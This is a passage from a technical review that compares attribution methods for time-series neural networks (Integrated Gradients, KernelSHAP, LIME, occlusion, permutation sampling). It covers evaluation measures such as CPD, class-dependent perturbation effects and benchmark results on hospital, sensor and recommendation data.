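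*TimeSliver* (2026) reverses the procedure and retrains the model on only the highest-ranked time points, starting with the best. The stated reason is that evidence in a time series is often spread over many steps, so removing a few may barely reduce the model's performance. The result still depends on whether zeros or estimated values replace the hidden points.

The third remedy needs only one extra network. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, developed it for models that predict what a user will watch from past interactions. It has four steps:

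1. Train model A normally and compute its attributions.
2. Train model B, the probe, with the same architecture, but replace each interaction with zeros with a probability of 5% during training.
3. Sort each user's interactions by model A's attributions and divide them into groups of 5%. Hide one group at a time and record model B's prediction.
4. Average the attributions and the predictions for each group over all users, and compute the correlation between the two averages.

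A correlation of −1 is best, because hiding groups with higher scores should lower the predicted probability more. Random scores averaged −0.07 on the shorter video histories, so not every ranking does well on this measure. It takes far less computation than ROAR, and the probe has learned to handle roughly as many gaps as the test creates.

The probe is still a different model from the one being explained. Two networks can be equally accurate and rely on different interactions, and training with gaps may lead the probe to rely on more of them. A faithful explanation of the original model could therefore score poorly when tested on the probe. The test gaps may also differ from the training gaps, because training hides interactions at random while the test hides the most important ones together, and these may be consecutive.

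The averaging in step 4 hides mistakes that cancel out between users. For the gradient methods, Pandey and colleagues also discard the signs of the attributions. An interaction that counted strongly against the prediction then ranks near the top, and hiding it raises the probability, which counts as an error in the test. Zeros also both fill the gaps and serve as the explainers' baseline, so methods that measure the distance from zero may have an advantage.

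Menadjiev and colleagues show how large this kind of advantage can be. They scored each explainer by the correlation between its attributions and the effects of removing the corresponding parts of the series. They ran this test twice, filling the gaps first with realistic generated stretches and then with cruder replacements. On their artificial data, IG scored −0.29 with realistic filling and 0.57 with crude filling. GRAIL, which uses the same generator as the realistic test, scored 0.87 with realistic filling and −0.18 with crude filling. On heart traces, GRAIL scored higher than IG with realistic filling and slightly lower with crude filling. An explainer tends to score well when the test removes parts of the series the same way the explainer does, so a ranking that holds under only one kind of removal is weak evidence of accuracy.

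### Cancellation, and a score designed to avoid it

Removing several important cells together can leave the output unchanged if their effects cancel out. For example, an additive model might output 0.5 at the baseline and 0.6 with three cells that contribute +0.4, −0.4 and +0.1. Removing the two most important cells leaves the output at 0.6, so a test that compares only the outputs before and after both removals would not detect either cell's effect.

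Jang and colleagues propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which removes cells one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adds up the size of every change:

CPD = sum over k = 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the series without its k highest-ranked cells, and K is the number of cells to remove. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. In a two-class model, a rise of 0.1 in one probability comes with a fall of 0.1 in the other, so the formula counts every change twice. The table below uses only one output to keep the arithmetic simple.

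| Cells removed, in order | Output at each stage | Change from start to end | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, then −0.4 (the correct ranking) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| +0.4, then +0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.1, then −0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The correct ranking comes last under the ordinary comparison and first under CPD. Removing all three cells gives a total of 0.9 in any order, so in an additive model CPD can separate good rankings from bad ones only when K is well below the number of cells.

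Its counterpart, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the cells with the lowest absolute scores first and adds up the changes in the same way, but lower totals are better. Here the correct ranking removes the +0.1 cell first and scores 0.1. A ranking that wrongly put either large cell last would remove that cell first and score 0.4. CPP can reveal when an explainer finds some important cells but gives others scores near zero.

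Results on the mortality data suggest that cancellation also matters in practice. When Jang and colleagues removed the top 10% of cells by absolute IG score, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with only 85.5% when they removed the top 10% by signed score. The cells removed under the signed ranking mostly pushed in one direction. By CPD, however, the absolute ranking did better, with 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed one.

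Tests of joint removal and CPD seem to suit different questions, although Jang and colleagues conclude that joint removal is unfair to methods with signed scores. A clinician who asks what made the risk so high wants the readings that raised it, and removing those together is a sensible test. CPD is better for finding every reading that moved the output in either direction.

### Problems with CPD

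The order of removal can inflate CPD. Suppose a model adds up four contributions of +5, +5, −5 and −5 to the log-odds and then converts the total, 0, to a probability of 0.5. Removing both positive cells first lowers the probability to almost 0, and removing the negative cells then returns it to 0.5, for a total change of 1.00. If we alternate positive and negative cells, each of the four removals moves the probability between 0.5 and almost 0, for a total of 1.97. All four cells are equally important, so the difference comes only from the order. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say explainers should not use the signs to order the cells.

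Adding up absolute changes also lets erratic responses accumulate instead of cancelling. The score of 0.342 came from removing 50 cells, which is an average change in predicted risk of only 0.0034 per cell after correcting for the double counting. CPD removes single cells, which leaves isolated zeros that no monitor would record, and the model's small, meaningless reactions to these zeros could make up a good part of such a total. These reactions would not necessarily affect all explainers equally, because some readings are further from zero than others.

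When CPD replaces removed cells with zeros, it uses the same baseline that IG usually does. In an additive model, IG's scores are then exactly the changes that CPD measures, so no other ranking can score higher. The choice of replacement still matters in real networks, which are not additive. On the mortality data with 10% of the cells removed, IG scored 0.549 and GradSHAP 0.522 with zeros, but IG scored 0.243 and GradSHAP 0.250 with averages. The second difference is smaller than the standard errors, so using averages removed IG's lead but did not clearly reverse the order. A CPD comparison should therefore include results for at least one replacement that none of the explainers uses as its baseline.

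### Scores that depend on the predicted class

A replacement value can also act as evidence for one of the classes. If a network associates a flat record with survival, flattening the important readings of a patient it predicts will survive will only raise the predicted probability of survival. A deletion test would then give even a perfect heatmap for this patient a poor score. The same test could work well for a patient the network predicts will die. The strong class preference that Le Nguyen and Ifrim found for all-zero series suggests that this problem is common.

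Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for this effect in four public datasets with series of 96 to 500 steps. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and computed five kinds of attribution for up to 300 test series per class. They then replaced 2% of the steps at a time, up to half of the series, and calculated degradation scores. The replacements included zeros, local averages, random noise and a range of constants.

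One study measured the imbalance between classes by subtracting a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. If both classes have the same number of series, the adjusted score equals the average score of the worse-scoring class.

In many cases the adjusted score was close to zero. For occlusion on the FordA dataset, with an InceptionTime network and zero replacement, the average was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about 0. The test detected nothing for half of the series, even though the average suggests moderate success on all of them. In the same setting, IG had an average of 0.173 and an adjusted score of 0.000. The effect was smaller on the dataset with seven classes, although averaging over all pairs of classes may have hidden some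 of it.

Replacing values with zeros or local averages often gave the highest average scores, but those scores also tended to fall the most after the adjustment. Choosing a replacement because it produces large effects can therefore make the problem worse. Unequal classes can also make it worse. In a hospital where most patients survive, for example, the average mostly reflects how the test behaves on survivors. Reporting a separate score for each class would reveal this and takes almost no extra work.

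An explainer may really work better on one class, so a difference between classes does not by itself show that the test is at fault. Baer and colleagues addressed this in a synthetic study by comparing degradation scores with planted signals. They hid a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend in 150-step series of random noise. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0, which gave eight datasets. They tested two networks and three explainers on these datasets.

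The planted-signal score was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. For example, when a ResNet had to distinguish weak from strong sine waves, occlusion located the strong waves much better, with a normalised area of 0.681, compared with 0.308 for the weak ones. But when values were replaced with zeros, occlusion's degradation score was 0.231 for the strong waves and 0.561 for the weak ones. The average correlation between the two scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29 across the datasets and classes.

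The explainers do seem to perform differently on the two classes, since even the planted-signal score differs between them. But that score is valid only if the network used the whole pattern, and the degradation score is valid only if the replacement values favor neither class. Either condition could fail in these experiments, so neither score can be used to correct the other.

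## Which methods have been most accurate in direct comparisons?

Among the faster methods, Integrated Gradients (IG) has the best record for accuracy in studies that ran several explainers on the same models and data. LIME and KernelSHAP have usually done worse, although each has beaten gradient methods on some data. Permutation sampling, a slower way to estimate Shapley values, beat IG in most of the tests that reported scores for both, but the newest studies did not test it.

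### Early studies found no clear winner

The comparisons published up to 2022 are now mostly of historical interest. They used artificial data, or small samples and default settings, and later studies have tried to correct these problems.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first direct comparisons. It used ten datasets with a small convolutional network, an LSTM and, where one was available, a larger ResNet. The researchers set the time points that each method scored highest to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost. On the small convolutional network, the loss was 0.48 for DeepLIFT, 0.25 for SHAP, 0.17 for points chosen at random and 0.16 for LIME. On all three kinds of network, SHAP did better than random choice and LIME did worse.

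On the LSTM, changing the points that DeepLIFT chose caused no loss under any of four ways of changing them, while setting random points to zero caused a loss of 0.13. A merely poor ranking should do about as well as a random one, so DeepLIFT probably failed to produce usable scores for that network.

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues benchmarked ten explainers on series of 50 variables and 50 steps with planted signals. They used four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with added attention to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a Transformer. In the table of variables and steps, the planted cells formed a box in the middle, a box that moved from series to series, a few variables over most of the series, or most variables over a few steps. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

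Most explainers found the right time steps but did not isolate the right variables. When a step contained the signal, they gave high scores to nearly all its variables, so recall across variables was high but precision was very low. In the hospital example, the heatmap would correctly highlight hour 40 but would mark temperature and sodium as well as lactate.

The architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer did, and no explainer was clearly better than the rest. On the LSTM, removing the highest-scoring cells lowered accuracy about as fast as removing random cells. An ordinary convolutional network that treated the whole table as an image gave cleaner heatmaps than the temporal convolutional network. Ismail and colleagues conclude that explainers fail when a series mixes the time and variable dimensions, but they leave open why this happens.

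In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object that a network can classify these datasets without learning anything about time, because adding a constant to some cells also shifts the average of the whole series, which is enough to identify the class. They add that a network may need only some of the altered cells, but that does not explain why the explainers highlighted variables that contained only noise.

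### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the explainers were better at finding time steps than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, can use the heatmaps of any explainer:

1. Compute the original heatmap.
2. Set every variable at one time step to zero, compute a new heatmap, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is the time score for that step. Repeat this for every step.
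3. Wherever the time score exceeds a threshold, do the same for one variable at a time to get the variable scores.
4. Multiply the two scores:

rescaled score of variable i at step t = time score of t · variable score of i

A variable can therefore rank high only if masking it changes the heatmap and the time step also matters. Both factors are sums of absolute changes, so the scores have no sign. The scores also no longer add up to the change in the output. The method requires many more heatmaps, though a high threshold limits the number.

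The published figures are for plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network. Rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 with the box in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 with the moving box. DeepSHAP is more elaborate than plain gradients, which take little computation, but without rescaling it scored 0.344 and 0.288, below the rescaled gradients in both tests.

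The absolute scores are less impressive. In the normal version of the middle-box data, more than 35% of the cells carry the signal, so a random ranking would get an area of about 0.35. Plain gradients did no better than that, and rescaling raised their score only slightly above it.

Rescaling also improved the heatmaps of most other explainers, but not those of SmoothGrad and GradSHAP. Ismail and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's random noise caused this, and the same reasoning would apply to GradSHAP. If a heatmap varies from run to run, some of the change after masking a variable is noise.

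### The same methods in a different order on each dataset

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) used mostly real data instead of planted signals in *Time to Focus*. They used one convolutional architecture (a version of the image network AlexNet for series) and 100 test series from each of six datasets. They left the explainers at their default settings because tuning them would require knowledge of the data that users may not have.

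One of their tests starts from a series of zeros and restores the original cells in order of importance. The score is the percentage of cells that must be restored before 90% of the predictions match the original ones, so lower is better.

| Method | CharacterTrajectories | ECG5000 | FaceDetection | FordA | UWaveGesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 11 | 63 | 70 | 12 |
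| GradSHAP | 15 | 15 | 60 | 69 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 19 | 9 | 16 | 43 | 33 |
| LIME | 15 | 8 | 49 | 79 | 13 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 70 | 90 | 16 |
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 10 | 68 | 65 | 9 |

On FordA, a set of engine recordings, occlusion needed 43% of the cells, IG 70% and KernelSHAP 90%. On UWaveGesture, a set of hand movements, IG needed 12% and occlusion 33%. A study that used only one of these datasets could rank either occlusion or IG above the other, depending on which dataset it used. On the sixth dataset, which contains isolated anomalies, every explainer needed 1%, so the 90% threshold could not separate them.

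The results also depend on the threshold. When Mercier and colleagues required all 100 predictions on FordA to match, occlusion needed 96% of the cells, and IG and KernelSHAP each needed 98%, because the most difficult series determines the result. The starting point can also distort the test. If a network already assigns a series of zeros to one class, as Le Nguyen and Ifrim found for most of their classifiers, every series with that prediction matches before the test restores any cells.

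The FaceDetection results are the weakest evidence in the table because the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.60 on the full test set, with just two classes. Even a faithful explanation of such a network would reveal little of value.

Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, had the best restoration test results on both FaceDetection and FordA, needing 2% and 33% of the cells respectively. However, its heatmaps on CharacterTrajectories changed little when Mercier and colleagues replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random ones. The heatmaps therefore reflect the first few layers more than the full computation, which the good restoration scores did not show.

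Infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of altering the input, differed little between explainers. On FordA it ranged from 1.354 for IG to 1.399 for feature permutation, a difference of 3.4%. Across the six datasets, the difference between best and worst averaged 7.2%. Mercier and colleagues rate the gradient methods slightly better on this measure, but they do not report how much the results would vary with a different sample of 100 series. They conclude that no method or family of methods is best in every respect.

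### Jang and colleagues: a new measure and a new winner

By 2025, much of the research on explaining time series had moved to specialised methods that learn which parts of a series to mask. Jang and colleagues challenged this trend by testing 14 explainers with cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which removes cells one at a time and adds up every change in the output. Their own explainer, TIMING, modifies integrated gradients (IG).

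Ordinary IG scales the whole series down towards zero, so the relative sizes of the readings stay the same along the path. At each point on the path, TIMING instead picks random segments, each covering one variable for several consecutive steps, and leaves them at their actual values. It scales the remaining cells as IG does and computes the gradient. A cell's score is its value times its average gradient over the points where TIMING scaled it.

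The two small models show what this changes. Suppose the other reading stays fixed half the time.

| | IG, both readings move | Only this reading moves | TIMING average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, each reading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B, first reading | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Model B, second reading | 4 | 12 | 8 |

When only one reading moves, its score is the same as its occlusion score, so TIMING lies between IG and occlusion. The totals are 0.5 instead of 1 for model A and 18 instead of 12 for model B. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING lacks completeness and argue that considering several contexts makes up for it.

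The main comparison of the explainers used the MIMIC-III mortality data and a single-layer GRU. The table includes Extrmask, a specialised method that learns both a mask and the replacement values. CPD covers the removal of 50 cells. The other two measures use 20% of the cells, selected at once, and cross-entropy measures how far the prediction moves when those cells are removed.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
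|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.132 | 0.004 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 0.136 | 0.003 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.485 | −0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.374 | 0.003 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 0.103 | −0.019 |
| Occlusion | 0.016 | 0.101 | 0.016 |

On CPD, IG scored more than twice as high as DeepLIFT and almost five times as high as LIME. The gaps between TIMING, IG and GradSHAP are much less certain, because each of their scores has a standard error of 0.021. However, all the explainers were tested on the same five data splits, so small differences are somewhat more informative than the standard errors alone would suggest.

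The methods rank differently on the two older measures, cross-entropy and sufficiency. Extrmask leads on both, DeepLIFT beats IG on cross-entropy, and LIME beats IG on sufficiency. Jang and colleagues attribute the specialised methods' lead to their tendency to select cells that all push the prediction in the same direction, so the cells' effects don't cancel out.

Occlusion's score is hard to believe. When occlusion replaces values with zeros, it ranks first the cell whose removal changes the output most, and the first step of CPD measures that same change. Occlusion therefore starts with the best possible choice and should not score 20 times lower than IG. Jang and colleagues describe occlusion as replacing values with zeros or uniform noise. Noise would explain part of the gap, since it also made occlusion perform very poorly in Leung and colleagues' spike test. Augmented occlusion scored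 0.120.

Which method scores highest also depends on what replaces the removed cells. When the test removed 10% of the cells and replaced them with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, ahead of both IG and GradSHAP. When it replaced them with averages, TIMING scored 0.250, the same as GradSHAP and 0.007 above IG, a difference within the standard error.

On five other datasets, IG and GradSHAP had similar scores, while TIMING's advantage varied widely. When values were replaced with zeros, TIMING's CPD was 1% higher than the best rival's on household freezer power readings and 110% higher on simulated boiler faults. In a separate test on the mortality data, holding random single cells fixed instead of segments raised IG's score from 0.342 to at most 0.354, so using segments accounts for only about half of TIMING's small gain there.

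The three leading methods ranked in the same order on a convolutional network and a Transformer, but their scores were not comparable between networks. For example, IG's CPD was 0.925 on the convolutional network and 0.103 on the Transformer, for the same task and number of removed cells.

LIME did much better on artificial data. Jang and colleagues used two datasets, Switch-Feature and State, each with three variables and a hidden state that determines which variable sets the label. On Switch-Feature, LIME's precision score was 0.949, compared with 0.918 for both IG and DeepLIFT, 0.902 for occlusion and 0.892 for GradSHAP. On State, LIME scored 0.944 and DeepLIFT 0.926. LIME also matched the gradient methods on CPD there. These series have only 300 and 600 cells, compared with 1,536 in the mortality data, so LIME had far fewer coefficients to estimate.

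Jang and colleagues found that IG beat many specialised methods, but they did not test KernelSHAP or permutation sampling, so their results do not show whether IG also beats estimates of Shapley values.

### Nine comparisons on hospital records

Fan and colleagues included KernelSHAP in their 2026 study of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a Transformer, and a version of StageNet with an attention layer, which gave nine pairs of task and network. They explained about 1,000 samples to make the comparison fair. IG used 50 steps and LIME used 200 masked copies.

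Each explainer's score was its comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus its sufficiency, so an explainer had to do well on both measures to score highly. The table shows how many of the nine pairs the method in each row won.

| | Against DeepLIFT | Against LIME | Against KernelSHAP | Against random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 6 | 7 | – | 9 |
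| DeepLIFT | – | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| LIME | 4 | – | 2 | 6 |

IG was clearly the strongest of these four, and when another explainer beat it, the margin was narrow. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' ranking, even though Fan and colleagues used measures that remove cells together, the practice CPD was meant to replace. IG's advantage over LIME and DeepLIFT therefore does not depend on using CPD.

In Fan and colleagues' counts, KernelSHAP was behind only IG and gradient-weighted attention, a specialised method that combines a network's attention weights with their gradients. They understate this result in their summary, where they write that KernelSHAP falls behind the gradient-based approaches. KernelSHAP beat DeepLIFT in six of the nine pairs, and it also won six against GIM, which adjusts gradients for the way attention redistributes weight. It never lost to random scores, while DeepLIFT and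 LIME each lost to them three times.

If two explainers were equally good and the nine pairs were independent, a given explainer would still win at least six pairs about 25% of the time and at least seven about 9% of the time. It would win all nine, as IG did against LIME, only once in 512 trials. These probabilities are approximate because the pairs share three datasets and three architectures, so they are not fully independent. The evidence for IG over LIME is strong, but KernelSHAP's lead over DeepLIFT could be due to chance.

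The Transformer predicted the correct length-of-stay category only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or 59% for the other two networks. Fan and colleagues suggest that this low accuracy is why gradient-weighted attention did poorly on the Transformer's length-of-stay predictions.

Gradient-weighted attention could be used on six of the nine pairs. It beat KernelSHAP in five of them and IG in four. This makes it a serious alternative for networks with attention, but four wins out of six do not establish that it is more faithful than IG.

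### Long histories of clicks and ratings

In 2026, Pandey and colleagues tested what happens when the same kind of series becomes much longer, which the hospital studies do not show. They used the short-video histories of 100 users from the KuaiRand dataset. The network predicted whether a user would watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds, given either 100 or 1,000 earlier interactions. A second task, on the MovieLens dataset, was to predict the next film from 200 ratings.

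All the results below are for one kind of convolutional network. They are correlations between the attributions and the probe's predictions, and the best possible score is −1.

| Method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
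| LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| Random scores | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |

KernelSHAP matched the gradient methods on the shorter video histories. When the histories grew to 1,000 interactions, KernelSHAP's score weakened to −0.823 and LIME's weakened from −0.582 to −0.224 (more negative is better), while all three gradient methods stayed below −0.9. LIME's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.207 on the short histories and 0.167 on the long ones, so it is uncertain how much it declined. It was far behind the other methods at both lengths.

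History length alone cannot explain LIME's results, because LIME did well on the films, where histories were twice as long as the shorter video histories. It scored −0.897 there, and KernelSHAP scored −0.867. GradSHAP was the weakest of the five methods on the films, at −0.792, although Pandey and colleagues name it and IG as the most faithful methods across all settings. Only IG scored below −0.9 in all three columns.

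The film histories may have been easier to explain. IG gave much more importance to the most recent films than to the rest, as expected when the task is to predict what comes next. The test divides each history into 20 groups, and a single group with very high attributions and a large effect can produce a correlation close to −1 even if the other 19 are poorly ordered. LIME may therefore have needed to identify only the last few films to achieve a strong correlation.

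Pandey and colleagues ran GradSHAP with baselines of zero and no added noise, so with enough samples its attributions should equal those of IG. Yet the two methods' scores on the films differ by 0.16, probably because GradSHAP used 20 random points on the path, while IG used 20 steps chosen in advance. If so, the problem lies in the sampling and not in the quantity that GradSHAP estimates.

DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP had identical results in every column because DeepSHAP's baselines were also almost exactly zero, so together they count as a single piece of evidence for DeepLIFT. All of DeepLIFT's results here come from a convolutional network, while its failures in Fan and colleagues' study involved attention. The two studies are therefore compatible, and DeepLIFT can be about as faithful as IG on one architecture but no better than random on another.

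### Shapley values without KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's weak results don't appear to mean that Shapley values themselves are a poor guide to what a network uses. Turbé and colleagues tested KernelSHAP alongside permutation sampling, and both methods would converge to the same values with enough model runs.

Turbé and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a Transformer on three datasets: FordA, electrocardiograms and synthetic series in which the class depends on patterns in time. They corrupted the series during training as well as during the test, so that the test inputs would resemble the training data. In each training batch, they replaced up to 80% of the series with random noise in short blocks. The networks therefore learned to handle this noise, and the test used the same networks that were being explained rather than a separate probe.

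The main measure was the area under a curve showing how far the predicted probability fell as noise replaced the cells with the highest positive scores. Higher is better. These are the results on FordA:

| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.650 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| GradSHAP | 0.283 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
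| DeepSHAP | 0.296 | 0.487 | 0.330 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.248 | 0.483 | 0.309 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.207 | 0.247 | 0.272 |
| Random scores | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.248 |

Permutation sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. DeepSHAP beat it in the ninth, the heart traces with the convolutional network. KernelSHAP came last of the six explainers in all nine and did worse than random scores in four. Permutation sampling also estimates Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's poor results come from its estimates rather than from the Shapley value itself. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also found KernelSHAP substantially worse than the other explainers, including LIME, on time series where the correct explanation was known.

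IG scored higher than DeepLIFT in all nine combinations, although the difference on FordA with the convolutional network was only 0.002. IG scored higher than GradSHAP in five combinations and lower in four. Permutation sampling scored higher than IG in all nine, but its lead varied widely. On FordA, the lead was 0.014 with the convolutional network and 0.212 with the Transformer.

The comparison left out LIME and occlusion, and the table reports no standard errors. The comparison also measures only how well the scores rank the cells. When Turbé and colleagues checked the sizes of the scores, none of the explainers' scores matched the effects of removing the cells. A cell with a score of 0.1 was generally more important than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for a tenth of a prediction of 1. A clinician should therefore read these heatmaps as rankings, even when the scores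 satisfy completeness.

### Which results hold under different tests

Comparing the same two explainers across studies is more reliable than comparing overall rankings, because each study tested a different set of explainers. IG beat LIME in all nine hospital comparisons, in all three of Pandey and colleagues' tests, and on the mortality data when measured by CPD. LIME did well mainly on small artificial series, on sufficiency, and on some of Mercier and colleagues' datasets. IG also beat DeepLIFT on most recurrent and attention networks, but the two were much closer on convolutional networks.

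Permutation sampling has the best evidence of being more accurate than IG. It won all nine of Turbé and colleagues' comparisons. In Mercier and colleagues' table, it needed fewer cells than IG on three of the five datasets and tied on another. The three studies from 2025 and 2026 did not include it, so IG's recent success is partly due to weaker competition.

It is still unclear whether IG or occlusion is more accurate. Mercier and colleagues' results split three to two in favour of occlusion, and the very low score that Jang and colleagues reported for occlusion is suspect. The separate studies by Fan, Pandey and Turbé and their colleagues did not test occlusion. There is therefore less evidence for preferring IG to a carefully implemented occlusion method than the number of published benchmarks suggests.

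The table covers the general-purpose methods only, and "weakest" refers to those that the study included in that test.

| Study | Test | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | Planted cells | No clear winner | No clear loser |
| Mercier and colleagues | Restoring cells, FordA | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
| Mercier and colleagues | Restoring cells, UWaveGesture | Permutation sampling | Occlusion |
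| Mercier and colleagues | Infidelity | Only slight differences | Only slight differences |
| Jang and colleagues | CPD on mortality data, zeros | IG, just ahead of GradSHAP | Occlusion |
| Jang and colleagues | CPD on mortality data, averages | GradSHAP and IG, about level | Augmented occlusion |
| Jang and colleagues | Sufficiency on mortality data | LIME | Occlusion |
| Jang and colleagues | Precision on artificial data | LIME | Augmented occlusion |
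| Fan and colleagues | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency combined | IG | LIME |
| Pandey and colleagues | Probe, 100 videos | GradSHAP, with IG, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP close | LIME |
| Pandey and colleagues | Probe, 1,000 videos | GradSHAP, with DeepLIFT and IG close | LIME |
| Pandey and colleagues | Probe, films | IG | GradSHAP and DeepLIFT |
| Turbé and colleagues | Replacing cells in networks trained with noise | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP |

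## Why do gradient methods often match costlier ones, and where do they fail?

Integrated Gradients (IG) usually takes less computation than KernelSHAP, yet it has outperformed it in most recent comparisons of the two. Four things might explain this: a backward pass yields more information than a forward pass, IG estimates nearly the same quantity as the Shapley value, averaging along a path corrects the worst fault of plain gradients, and some tests may favour certain methods by design. Part of each explanation has been proved or measured, but how much each contributes to the benchmark results remains conjecture.

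### More information from each run

The advantage of a backward pass grows with the size of the record. A record of 186 variables over 48 hours has 8,928 cells, so estimating its gradient by finite differences, nudging one cell at a time, takes 8,929 forward passes. The estimate is also inexact, because small nudges increase rounding error and large ones increase approximation error (*How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026).

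A backward pass computes the exact gradient using a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, however many cells there are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) identifies this result as the Baur–Strassen theorem. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below six and typically at two or three, though the backward pass also needs extra memory.

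LIME estimates its coefficients from forward passes alone. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 masked copies. For a record of 8,928 cells, 200 copies would give 200 equations for 8,928 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the copies perfectly, and the result would depend on the penalty. KernelSHAP has the same limit. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that even when the output is a simple sum of the players' effects, KernelSHAP is guaranteed to be exact only when the masks determine every coefficient, which would take at least 8,927 masks for this record.

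How much this matters depends on how many cells the model uses. Suppose the model is linear with k equally important cells, each copy hides every cell with probability ½, and the regression has no proximity weights and a very light ridge penalty. An important cell then gets only about 2% of its true score on average (200/8,928), and the other important cells add noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly √(200/k), or about 14 for one important cell, 3 for 20 and 1 for 200. LIME can therefore find a few decisive readings even with far fewer copies than cells, but it fails when the evidence is spread out. That might be why it did well on the film histories, where the last few films probably mattered most. Masking segments instead of cells also removes the shortage of copies, but the explanation is less detailed.

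*Adalina* (2026) proves that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP reaches a total error of ε with a number of runs proportional to n log n / ε², where n is the number of players. For 8,928 players, n log n is about 81,000. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives a larger figure, of order n log⁴ n, for KernelSHAP's secondary errors to become negligible. Both are upper bounds on the runs needed, so fewer may be enough in practice.

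Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, go further and call it wasteful not to use the gradient when a model is smooth and its inputs are continuous. The gradient is the exact linear approximation at the input, while LIME's coefficients are a noisy estimate of something similar. They prove that if an input's score must be proportional to the change in output when that input changes, a method either matches the gradient or relies on a worse approximation. But the proof concerns very small changes, and a clinician may ask about a large one, such as a lactate of 6 instead of 1. LIME was also robust overall in their experiments.

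A method can do well with forward passes alone if it runs enough of them. Permutation sampling uses only forward passes, and it beat IG in all nine of Turbé and colleagues' comparisons. IG loses its computational advantage without the backward pass. On the 1,536-cell mortality record, estimating 50 gradients by finite differences takes 76,850 model runs, the same number as 50 passes of permutation sampling.

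### A shared target

IG and Shapley estimates may also agree because they are often estimates of the same number. IG is the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to inputs that change continuously. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* connects the two by dividing each reading's move from its baseline to its actual value into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each reading's steps. When m is large, a random order of the steps moves all the readings forward at nearly the same pace, so it stays close to IG's straight path.

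Model B, x₁² · x₂ at the input (2, 3), shows the change from one method to the other.

| Steps per reading | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 7.98 | 4.02 |
| Limit (IG) | 8 | 4 |

The first reading gains because squaring makes its later steps count for more, and by then the second reading has usually moved further too.

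Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. In a multilinear function, no product contains the same input twice. An additively separable function adds up a separate function of each input. So x₁ · x₂ and x₁² + x₂ both qualify, but model B does not.

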